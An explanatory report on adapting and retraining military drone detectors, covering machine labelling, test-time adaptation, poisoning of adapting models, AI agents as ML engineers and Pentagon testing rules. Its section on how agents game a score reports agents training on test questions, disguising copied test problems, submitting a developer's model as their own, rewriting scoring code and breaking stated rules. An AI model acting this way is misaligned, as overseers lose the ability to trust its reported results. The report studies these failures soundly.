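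That result is encouraging, but food is among the most photographed subjects on the web. On unfamiliar subjects, the AI model that judged outlines worked without extra training, but the one that checked for missed objects needed some human help. Missed objects are the main worry with camouflage. If the large model overlooks a truck, the truck counts as background in training, just as it would if human labellers had missed it, and labelling more frames the same way will only reinforce the mistake.

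Robicheaux and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which they trained a detector on a tenth of the labels and used it to label the remaining images for a second detector of the same size. Scores rose by 1.2 to 2 points, whereas real labels for those images would have added about 15. Labels from a much stronger model should help more, but only with objects that model recognises.

Machine labels don't always save people time, either. Video labellers who started from the machine's proposals took 54 minutes per phrase and clip instead of 38, although they outlined 9 per cent more objects. On still images, however, AI checkers roughly doubled the speed of the whole labelling process. They helped most with confirming that an object was absent, which is useful for drone footage of empty fields.

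Detectors trained on labels from the same large model also inherit that model's weaknesses. If thirty Ukrainian companies all used SAM 3 for labelling, their detectors might all miss the same disguise. Meta has released SAM 3 publicly, so the other side can study it too.

### Army buses and school buses

A detector that recognises vehicles in any paint may also flag civilian ones, a danger De Cubber described to RFE/RL with the example of army and school buses. Open-vocabulary detectors increase this danger because they are designed to generalise. The prompt "bus" covers both kinds, and "military bus" helps only if the model can distinguish between them.

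One answer is to follow a broad detector with a narrower check. The detector finds every bus, whatever its colour, and a separate model then checks whether each one belongs to the army. The 2026 competition winner works this way. Its detector finds as many candidates as possible, and a small classifier, trained on the few examples, then confirms, changes or deletes the class of each confident detection. Gare and colleagues instead put a yes-or-no question about each box to a large model. This reduced the weight of false alarms, but it takes longer when there are more boxes.

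Suppose 1,000 buses use a road, 50 of them military. The broad detector marks 48 of the military buses and 900 of the civilian ones, so only 5 per cent of its detections are right. If the second check keeps 90 per cent of the marked military buses and 2 per cent of the marked civilian ones, 43 military and 18 civilian buses remain. Recall is then 86 per cent and precision 70 per cent. The check has removed 98 per cent of the false alarms, but an army that attacked every remaining bus would still hit 18 civilian ones.

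The check also relies on differences between the two kinds of bus, such as paint, markings or a roof-mounted aerial, and an opponent can change most of these. If he paints his buses in civilian colours and the check then keeps only 30 per cent of them, 14 of the 50 remain on the list, along with the same 18 civilian buses. The broad detector still works, but engineers have to retrain the check.

Retraining the check should take less work than retraining a whole detector, because the classifier is small and the broad detector has already drawn the boxes. A labeller only has to say which buses are military. But a large general model helps least with this part of labelling, because someone has to know whose bus it is. If the civilian colours are good enough, an operator can't tell from the picture and has to watch where the bus goes or who gets out.

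## Models that adapt on the device

When a drone encounters fog, a new lens or fresh paint, somebody normally has to send it a new model. Some models can instead change while they are in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself using the unlabelled images it receives. In continual learning, it is trained further on new examples, labelled by people or by the model itself, while the developer tries to preserve its existing abilities. If either method worked reliably on a drone, the update lag could fall to minutes, and an army would not need an engineer for each change.

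### How Tent makes a model more certain

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. It uses the normalisation layers that many networks contain, which keep the numbers passing through the network within their usual range. For each feature x, such a layer subtracts the mean μ, divides by the spread σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

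x′ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

An ordinary model keeps the μ and σ it learned in training. Fog lowers the contrast of an image, so the features have a different mean and a smaller spread, and later layers receive numbers outside the range they learned to use. Tent recalculates μ and σ from each new batch of images. It then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1 per cent of the model's values, so that its predictions become more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, where p is the probability the model gives to each class:

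H = −Σ p × log p

Suppose a model must decide whether part of an image shows a truck or only background. It gives a truck in fog a probability of 0.6, so the background gets 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). Raising the truck's probability to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. Tent adjusts the model's settings to lower the entropy, which improves the answer in this case because the object is a truck.

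If stripes have lowered another truck's probability to 0.27, the entropy is 0.58. To reach the right answer, the model would have to pass through 0.5, where entropy peaks at 0.69. Entropy falls in the other direction, so Tent pushes the truck's probability towards 0.05 and the model becomes confidently wrong. Tent adjusts the same settings for a whole batch of images, so correct predictions on the other images may help correct the prediction for the striped truck. But if most predictions in the batch are wrong, they also push the model towards the wrong answer.

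Test results fit this explanation. On photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, Tent had an error rate of 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent when the model only recalculated μ and σ. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

Test-time adaptation therefore handles changes in weather or camera better than changes in a vehicle's paint. Fog changes every part of every image, but a truck painted with stripes covers only a few hundred pixels, so it hardly affects the mean or the spread.

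### Adapting for 7.5 million images

Early tests of adaptive models were short and often restarted the model for each kind of disturbance. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran models continuously on 7.5 million images, equivalent to 69 hours of video at 30 frames a second. One disturbance gradually changed into another, such as fog into rain. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a model that had never adapted, a failure they call collapse.

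An alternative, RDumb, adapts much like the other methods but resets the model to its original state every 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of images that a common image classifier got right at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculating the mean and spread only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
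| EATA, which penalises large changes to the model | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA did not collapse here, but on a different type of network it fell to 38.5 per cent, below the unadapted model's 42.0 per cent. Recalculating the mean and spread, the simplest method in the table, produced much of the gain without collapsing.

Resetting works because adaptation is fast and the damage builds up slowly. The method underlying RDumb reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, the equivalent of seven minutes of video. With 64 images per step, RDumb reset the model every 64,000 images, or about 36 minutes. A real drone might need longer to adapt because neighbouring video frames are so alike.

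Later researchers have tried to improve on resetting at fixed intervals. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports a method that beat RDumb at every interval tested. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model when its predictions start to drift and gains 2 to 3 percentage points. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes resets because accuracy drops sharply right after each one and no single interval is likely to suit every case. A drone that reset itself just as it reached its target would lose accuracy when its operator most needed it.

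### Detectors, drone video and small computers

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, calls test-time adaptation "barely explored in detection". A detector's certainty about an object's class is little guide to where it should draw the box. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) adapts a large general detector, but it measures time and memory on a desktop graphics card and acknowledges that adapting adds delay. *UAV-OVO* (2026), which recognises human actions in drone video, leaves the model's parameters fixed because updating them during the video may be resource-intensive or unstable.

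Memory is often the tightest limit. To adjust its settings, Tent works backwards through the network to calculate how each one affected the entropy, so it must store intermediate results from many layers. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that methods of this kind ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, when processing 64 images at a time.

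The paper's own method corrects only the numbers passing through the network. For example, a feature might have a mean of 10 and a spread of 2 in training, but a mean of 6 and a spread of 1 in fog. A value of 7 in fog is one spread above the mean, which corresponds to 12 in training. At most points in the network, the method moves the number only halfway, to 9.5, because a full correction can overshoot. The method needs 0.17 megabytes of extra memory. Accuracy on disturbed photographs rose by 3.8 percentage points for the full-precision model and by more than 6 points for versions compressed to fit small devices. The most heavily compressed version started at 28.4 per cent, so it still got most images wrong.

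Smaller models leave more room for adaptation on the device. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested adaptation on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a Jetson. The best method, SHOT, groups similar images and uses the groups to assign provisional labels. With 512 images, it raised accuracy 2.25-fold and needed only 8 per cent more peak memory on the Raspberry Pi. Another method, Tent, did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer.

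Adaptation must also be fast, because a drone can't stop and wait for its model. *Tempora* (2026) notes that most evaluations hold back the next images until adaptation has finished, whereas in real use a slow method misses images or gives late results. One method that avoids backpropagation, in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025), needs 696 megabytes and adds 87 milliseconds to the network's 652 per image. At 20 metres per second, a drone would fly about 15 metres between results, about 13 of them because of the network itself.

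Published energy figures are harder to find. Danilowski and colleagues monitored processor load and memory instead. On a flying drone, the energy used for adaptation probably matters little. If the motors draw 200 watts and the computer 10 (both assumed), doubling the computer's consumption would shorten a 30-minute flight by less than a minute and a half. The extra consumption could matter far more for a battery-powered microphone or buoy, where the computer may use much of the energy.

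### Learning new drones and forgetting old ones

Continual learning uses labeled examples, so it can teach a model things that test-time adaptation can't, such as a new class. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples destroys old skills.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a thermal drone detector on three collections of footage, one after another. The third contained almost only tiny, distant drones. Training on it cut the detector's score on the first collection from 64.0 out of 100 to 6.8, and the score for large, near drones fell to zero. Even on the third collection, the detector's score never rose above 8.3.

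Mixing old images into the new training, called replay, limits the damage. Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 old images, 75 for each of four size groups. The score on the first collection ended at about 36, or about 45 when they picked the images at random within each group. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be chance. Uncompressed, 300 such images take up roughly 100 megabytes, which even a cheap drone could store. However, an opponent who captured the drone would also get the images.

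Replay worked much better in an easier experiment. In *Learning on the Fly*, Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026) taught a small detector five classes in turn, including ground vehicles, drones and people. When they kept 5 per cent of the old images, the average score was 83.0 if they chose images on which the detector had got worse, and 61.2 if they chose at random. When they kept 25 per cent, the method of choosing hardly mattered. A large model had labelled the drone footage, and people needed to correct only about 200 of 14,400 frames. But the setting was a classroom with familiar objects, and no one was trying to hide.

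Neither experiment shows that a drone can do this training itself. Nae and colleagues timed detection, not training, on a Raspberry Pi, at 207 milliseconds per image. Nguyen and colleagues used about 100 hours on a supercomputer for all their runs, on machines with four graphics cards each. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026), which includes a test on recognising crop disease from leaf images, warns that training on the device can make a model forget so much that its predictions become undependable. Methods with safeguards adequately reduced the problem.

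### A drone that does not come back

A one-way strike drone that adapts to morning fog loses that adaptation when it is destroyed, and the next one starts from the original model. Adapting on the device is more useful for reconnaissance drones and underwater vehicles because they return.

Drones could share what they learn through a common pool. *AdaptFly* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet whose better-equipped drones search for small additions to the model's input that improve its results, then put them in a pool that the whole fleet can use. This takes very little data and changes none of the model's weights. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy than a fixed model, including in flights with real drones in varied weather. However, their models label every pixel of a scene rather than find hidden vehicles. Jamming could also cut the drones off from the pool.

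A base can also collect the video itself and train one new model for everybody. This is more robust because people can check the examples, but it is ordinary retraining, so the update lag returns.

### Misleading input

An opponent can feed misleading input to a model that adapts on the device. This can shift the model's settings so that it gets worse at recognising ordinary objects too. A decoy may therefore cause errors long after the drone has flown past it, whereas with a fixed model it would cause only one false alarm.

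*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that a small share of poisoned images could significantly degrade four adaptation methods, even after the models had adapted to normal images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier work gave the attacker too much knowledge and access. Under more realistic assumptions, they found the methods more robust than researchers had believed, although their own attack still did harm. An army would usually know even less about its enemy's model than the attacker in their study, and would have to carry out the attack using physical objects seen from a moving drone. The danger remains, but it is probably smaller than the first experiments suggested.

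Periodic resets limit how long the damage lasts. With RDumb's reset interval and 30 images a second, a corrupted model would return to its original state within about 36 minutes, which could be longer than the rest of the flight.

### A thousand versions that nobody tested

If an army tests one model and installs it on 1,000 drones, where each copy keeps learning, it may soon have 1,000 different models, none of which it has tested. If one of them mistakes a school bus for a military vehicle, investigators may be unable to reconstruct the version responsible. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an earlier US study that called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists learning in the field after a weapon's legal review as a risk, and proposes withdrawing a system's authorisation after an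 unauthorised learning update.

Developers can restrict how much a model may change, but the size of a change is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Tent adjusts less than 1 per cent of a model's values and still collapsed. In the thermal experiment, the third round of training moved the trained values less than the second but caused nearly all the forgetting. A limit on how far the values moved could have stopped the harmless second update and allowed the damaging third. Corrections like those of Cha and colleagues are easier to bound, because the model's weights stay as tested and the method caps how much it can stretch or shrink each number. Testers could try the model with weak and strong corrections, though not with every combination.

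A US Navy laboratory has built a prototype whose models can return to an approved version. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which is intended to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Each model has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved one only if it meets performance standards and a supervisor approves, although the operator can turn off this approval requirement. A monitor also tests the system on stored images for signs of forgetting, and it can trigger retraining or shut the system down.

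So far the evidence for this design comes from small images of rotated digits. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The monitor also has no labels for live images, so it relies partly on confidence as a substitute for accuracy. It would therefore work poorly with Tent, which raises confidence whether or not the model is right. A timed reset doesn't rely on confidence, and Press and colleagues tested it thoroughly in long runs, but only on classifiers and artificially corrupted photographs.

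### Remote updates are something else

None of the best-documented military systems is publicly known to adapt on the device. Zvook's listening stations and the Navy's mine-hunting drones receive new versions remotely, but people train those versions elsewhere. Even Lockheed's quickly retrained submarine detector changes only when operators on the ground send the aircraft an update.

Armed forces may have adapting models that they keep secret, and some products may recalculate the mean and spread of incoming images without their makers calling it adaptation. Public evidence supports using this modest correction for weather and new cameras, where it could save some retraining. An engineer would still have to choose how strongly to apply it and when to reset it, and the model would still need correctly labeled examples of a new vehicle or one painted with stripes.

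## AI agents as machine-learning engineers

If a model can't learn a new paint scheme by itself, someone has to collect labelled examples and retrain it. Machine-learning engineers have done that work so far, but an AI agent might take it over. An agent is a large language model combined with software that carries out its commands on a computer. It can read data, write and run training code, look at the errors and try again. AI companies already use agents heavily for this kind of work on language models, but there is much less public evidence about their use on detectors.

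### How an agent trains a model

The software around the language model works in a loop. It gives the model the task and a record of everything so far, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file, start a program or search the web. The software runs the command, adds the output to the record and repeats the cycle. When the record grows too long, the software condenses it and can drop an instruction.

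*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, that had ten hours and one data-centre graphics card to teach a small language model to write short computer programs. The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found training data on the web, wrote a training script with a filter to keep out the test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit almost six hours later, when it was 38 per cent complete.

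The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples and tried again. The next test crashed because a file was missing, so the agent identified the file from the error message and downloaded it. The model now solved 29 per cent of the problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more training run, which raised the score to 37 per cent. The whole job cost $4.62 in Claude usage.

A careful engineer would have timed a short trial first and seen that the original run needed almost 15 hours. The agent wasted more than half its time, but it recovered from both failures without help.

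### Tests with a fixed score

The best-known test of agents as machine-learning engineers is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given set of data, and compares the agents' results with the original human rankings. An agent must work alone and has 24 hours per competition (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). The best agent in 2024 earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. The highest figure that Rank and colleagues cited in March 2026 was 47 per cent, but it came from work published in 2025, so it probably understates what newer agents can do.

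Some of the Kaggle competitions involve images, but the organisers have already collected and labelled the data and chosen the scoring formula. In a war, those tasks are a large part of the work.

In another early test, agents gained less than people from extra time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* that human experts narrowly beat the best agents when both had eight hours for a research-engineering task. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. But the agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast, and at much lower cost.

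PostTrainBench, the test that produced the log, is closer to retraining. The agent must fine-tune an existing model, but it gets no training data, starter code or settings. Rank and colleagues gave each agent 28 separate jobs, pairing each of four small language models with each of seven subjects, such as mathematics, medical advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports newer agents' results separately for three of the four models. The table below includes the results for one of those three, Qwen3-4B.

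| What the score belongs to | Average over four models (March 2026) | One model, Qwen3-4B (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The same model, shown a few worked examples | 18.1 | – |
| The model after training by an agent | 23.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 36.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| The model developer's own fine-tuned version | 51.1 | 44.8 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because some models are easier to improve than others. The 23.2 is also less impressive than it looks, because untrained models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format, and a few worked examples fix much of that without any training. Progress has still been fast, since an agent released in September 2025 scored only 9.9.

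Agents did much better when the task was narrow. On function calling, one agent raised a Google model's score to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own fine-tuned version. Google had to train its version for many purposes, while the agent had only one. Updating a detector for a new coat of paint is similarly narrow. It would also be cheap, since a ten-hour job with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $50, including the graphics card, at the prices Rank and colleagues give.

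The averages include some complete failures. In TrainExplorer, an agent using the Chinese model Kimi K3 raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics from 21 to 76 but left its function-calling score at zero. If an army needs a particular update to work this week, a good result on another task doesn't make up for a failure.

There appears to be no public test in which an agent retrains an object detector without help. *NatureBench* (2026) lists nine collections of tests in which agents build, train or speed up models, and none is specifically about detectors. The nearest work may be in medicine, where *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (2026) uses agents to develop models that interpret scans. Kim's winning entry in the 2026 detection competition searched for its own training settings, which shows that software can do part of the job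 for detectors. But Kim's company had designed that search in advance, so the entry did not test whether an agent could cope with a broken script or a bad batch of labels.

### Figures from inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means an AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1 per cent in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

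According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff had done them. A separate copy of Claude then produced these ratings of how automated the work was. A model may well overrate its own contribution, so the rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26 per cent itself.

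Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from another Anthropic study that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something.

An outside evaluation supports the view that AI speeds up engineers' work mainly as an assistant. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data until late October, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and autonomous work did not yet account for much. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful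 from the public version.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of those that the company's agents completed successfully over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes jobs the agents failed to complete successfully. If they had succeeded at 80 per cent of all such jobs (an assumed figure), they would have succeeded without help at fewer than 40 per cent.

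OpenAI's researchers also found that agents were very good at fixing problems with the company's computing systems. Several teams used to hold sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding its sessions. The agents' skill at these repairs is probably the most relevant finding for retraining, because much of an engineer's routine work is fixing failed runs.

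The best independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model usage and its own computing budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial data sets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiment. They also ignored explicit instructions, including length limits, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Repeating one project with another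 company's model produced much the same failures.

The agents could carry out experiments but were poor at judging whether those experiments answered the question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but the flaws were serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

### Where retraining is easier than research

An engineer updating a detector follows a known procedure of adding the new images, keeping some old ones, running the training script and comparing the scores. The agents in PostTrainBench worked in a similar way. All of them relied mainly on ordinary supervised training, and they adjusted the data and settings instead of inventing methods. That limits what they can contribute to research, but a weekly update rarely needs a new method.

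A detector also has a clear score, since a program can count its missed trucks and false alarms on labelled test images. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tests with a fixed measure in which agents did better than human experts, for example at training a small language model more efficiently.

Once an engineer has written the script for a weekly update, ordinary software can run much of it without an agent. An agent becomes useful when the script fails, perhaps because a camera maker has changed its file format or the new images don't fit in memory. Without an agent, the update has to wait until an engineer is available.

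### Where retraining is harder

The first difficulty is getting labelled examples. Agents in PostTrainBench could search the web, which is full of mathematics problems and computer code, but nobody publishes labelled drone video of a paint scheme that appeared last week. Agents also have trouble creating their own training material. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether they could do the job of a data team for language models, and only one delivery in five had the right level of difficulty. Giving the agents four times as long tripled the score. An agent could also render images of the new paint scheme, but someone would still have to supply photographs for it to copy.

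The score can also be misleading. If the test images show last month's trucks, an agent can keep improving the score for days without making the model any better at finding this month's trucks. An agent that had tested Malizia and colleagues' landmine detectors only on artificial images would have reported success, although the detectors did much worse on real images.

Military networks are another obstacle. CSIS notes that Maven Smart System runs on classified networks, which severely limit the choice of language models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, said that connecting a model to such systems takes a lot of work, and that the Pentagon had depended on a single supplier. That supplier, Anthropic, refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon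 then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Neither the government nor its contractors have said publicly whether agents write any of Maven's code.

An army that replaced its engineers with agents could therefore become dependent on the company behind the agents, which can also refuse. Such a refusal would probably have less effect than one by engineers, because the army could switch to another model. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply models for classified networks. An army can also install a model with publicly available weights on its own servers, where no company can withdraw it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind, scored 30.3 in the same Qwen3-4B results, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 30.8. American forces might not trust a Chinese model with secret footage, but other armies might, and Kimi K3 is unlikely to remain the only good model with public weights.

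The remaining difference is that an opponent can adapt to the model. A truck crew may repaint its truck after a model has learned to recognize it, whereas mathematics problems stay the same after a model has learned to solve them. An opponent can also influence the training data by parking decoys where drones are sure to film them. An agent that sees only images and scores has no reason to doubt those pictures, but an engineer who talks to intelligence analysts might ask why so many trucks are suddenly parked in the open.

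### How agents game a score

Agents sometimes raise a score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues forbade their agents to train on the test questions and had another language model check each run for violations. The checking model flagged 23 runs by five agents for using test material. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs.

One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data, with a code comment explaining that this was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a file of supposedly new examples, and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After repeated failures, another agent submitted the developer's finished model as its own. In earlier trials, an agent had rewritten the scoring software to inflate its result.

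Some of this behavior may not involve anything like an intention to cheat. One test's questions were stored online under the label "train", and an agent repeatedly used them as training data. In another job, the same agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use a certain paid service to generate data. Hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway, probably because the rule had dropped out of its condensed record. The checker may also have flagged some runs wrongly and missed others.

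An agent could inflate a detector's score in similar ways. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if an agent splits a video at random into training and test frames, the model is tested on near-copies of its training data. An agent could also delete blurred pictures from the test set as "bad labels", which would raise recall because blurred trucks are harder to detect. A human engineer can make both mistakes, but an agent may try dozens of changes in a night and keep whichever scores best.

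The obvious protection is to store the test images where the agent can't read or change them and to give it only the score. Even then, choosing the best of many versions exaggerates the result. Suppose 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 80 per cent, are tested on 400 trucks. Chance typically moves a score by about 2 points either way, and the best of the 20 would typically score almost 84 if their errors were independent. Testing the chosen version on a second set of images, whose scores the agent never sees, would reveal the exaggeration.

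### Six steps at 95 per cent

Suppose a person still notices when a model has begun to fail, and software then does the other six steps: collecting, labelling, training, shrinking, testing and installing. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is:

0.95⁶ = 0.735

If an update takes six steps and each independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of updates work. An army that retrained one model every week would then have about 14 failed updates a year (52 × 0.265), and one that maintained ten models this way would have almost 140. For one model, the number falls to 3 if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and rises to 24 if each succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

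Nobody has published these rates for a military pipeline, and 95 per cent may be too high for some steps. If all the flags against Opus 4.6 were correct, misuse of test material alone would have spoiled 14 per cent of its runs. Denying the agent access to the test images should prevent most such cases.

Error detection and retries can greatly improve the result. Suppose software notices a share d of the failures at each step and then tries that step once more, with the same chance of success:

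chance that a step succeeds = 0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95

If the agent detects 80 per cent of failures and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and all six succeed in 93 per cent of updates. If it detects a second failure at the same step, it stops the update with a warning. If it misses a failure on either attempt, a faulty model reaches the drones without anyone knowing.

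| Share of failures that software notices | Updates that succeed | Failed updates a year with a warning | Silent failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 93% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 97% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Better failure detection helps far more than extra retries, which barely help because software repeats only the steps it detects as failed. With 80 per cent detection and unlimited retries, about three undetected failures a year would remain.

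The sum also assumes that a second attempt has a fair chance of success. If a simple script runs out of memory, it will run out again unless something changes. The agent in the log made a change each time, first using fewer examples and then fetching the missing file. Some developers now guide agents through this work more closely. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that makes planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping separate steps with fixed rules, and another that records which data sets an agent has tried. Such records should make an agent less likely to repeat a failed attempt.

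Crashes, missing files, interrupted transfers and sudden drops in the score are easy to notice. They also do limited harm, because the drones keep last week's model while the agent or an engineer fixes the problem. A silent failure can happen at any of the six steps:

- The collecting software gathers clear pictures from one road and none from the area where the new paint is common.
- The labelling model overlooks striped trucks.
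- Shrinking the model costs it the smallest, most distant trucks, but the average score hardly changes because the test set contains few of them.
- The test images show paint that the opponent has stopped using.
- The installer loads a model for one camera onto drones that carry another, and every drone confirms that the installation succeeded.

Silent failures may also repeat, which the calculation does not account for. If the labelling model misses striped trucks this week, it will miss them next week too. The army might then have a poor model for months instead of for three separate weeks in a year.

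Checking for silent failures takes more work than responding to warnings. In the 80 per cent row, an engineer gets a warning about once every two years, but somebody has to examine all 52 updates to find the three silent failures. AI companies have the same problem with the code their agents write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

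## Testing a retrained model without human testers

If an AI agent retrains a model every week, each version still needs to be checked for silent failures. Slow human testing would limit how often an army can update its models, however fast the training is, but if software does the testing, nobody may notice when a model starts to mistake school buses for army buses. The United States has published its main rules on testing changed weapons, so it is a useful case for comparing the speed of approval with the speed of retraining.

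### What the Pentagon requires after a change

The central rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it probably doesn't apply to the Navy's mine-hunting drones, whose models the Navy has updated in six days.

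Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must check every later change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. If the change creates a new operating state, they must test that state separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites machine learning as one thing that can change a system's operating state and so require it to be tested again.

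The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". But it doesn't specify how many days this may take, a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test images. Two offices could therefore both comply even if one tested the same retrained model much more thoroughly than the other.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether retraining a weapon to recognize targets with new paint requires new approval therefore depends on how broadly the officials worded the earlier one. If they approved a weapon against supply trucks in any camouflage, an update for striped trucks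 needs only testing, while adding buses to its targets would probably need a new review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review but not the testing, and the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. That June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews afterwards in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may stay secret.

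The Pentagon has fewer people to oversee testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The armed services run most tests themselves, but this office oversees the standards for testing changed weapons and approves the test plans for major ones. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the audit office GAO of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though the sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. According to UA.News' *GAO*, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI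 plan were incomplete in April.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy adds to the time pressure by setting a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fast deployment. The goal applies to large general-purpose models rather than detectors, but the two may compete for the same testers.

### Ninety days to approve a model

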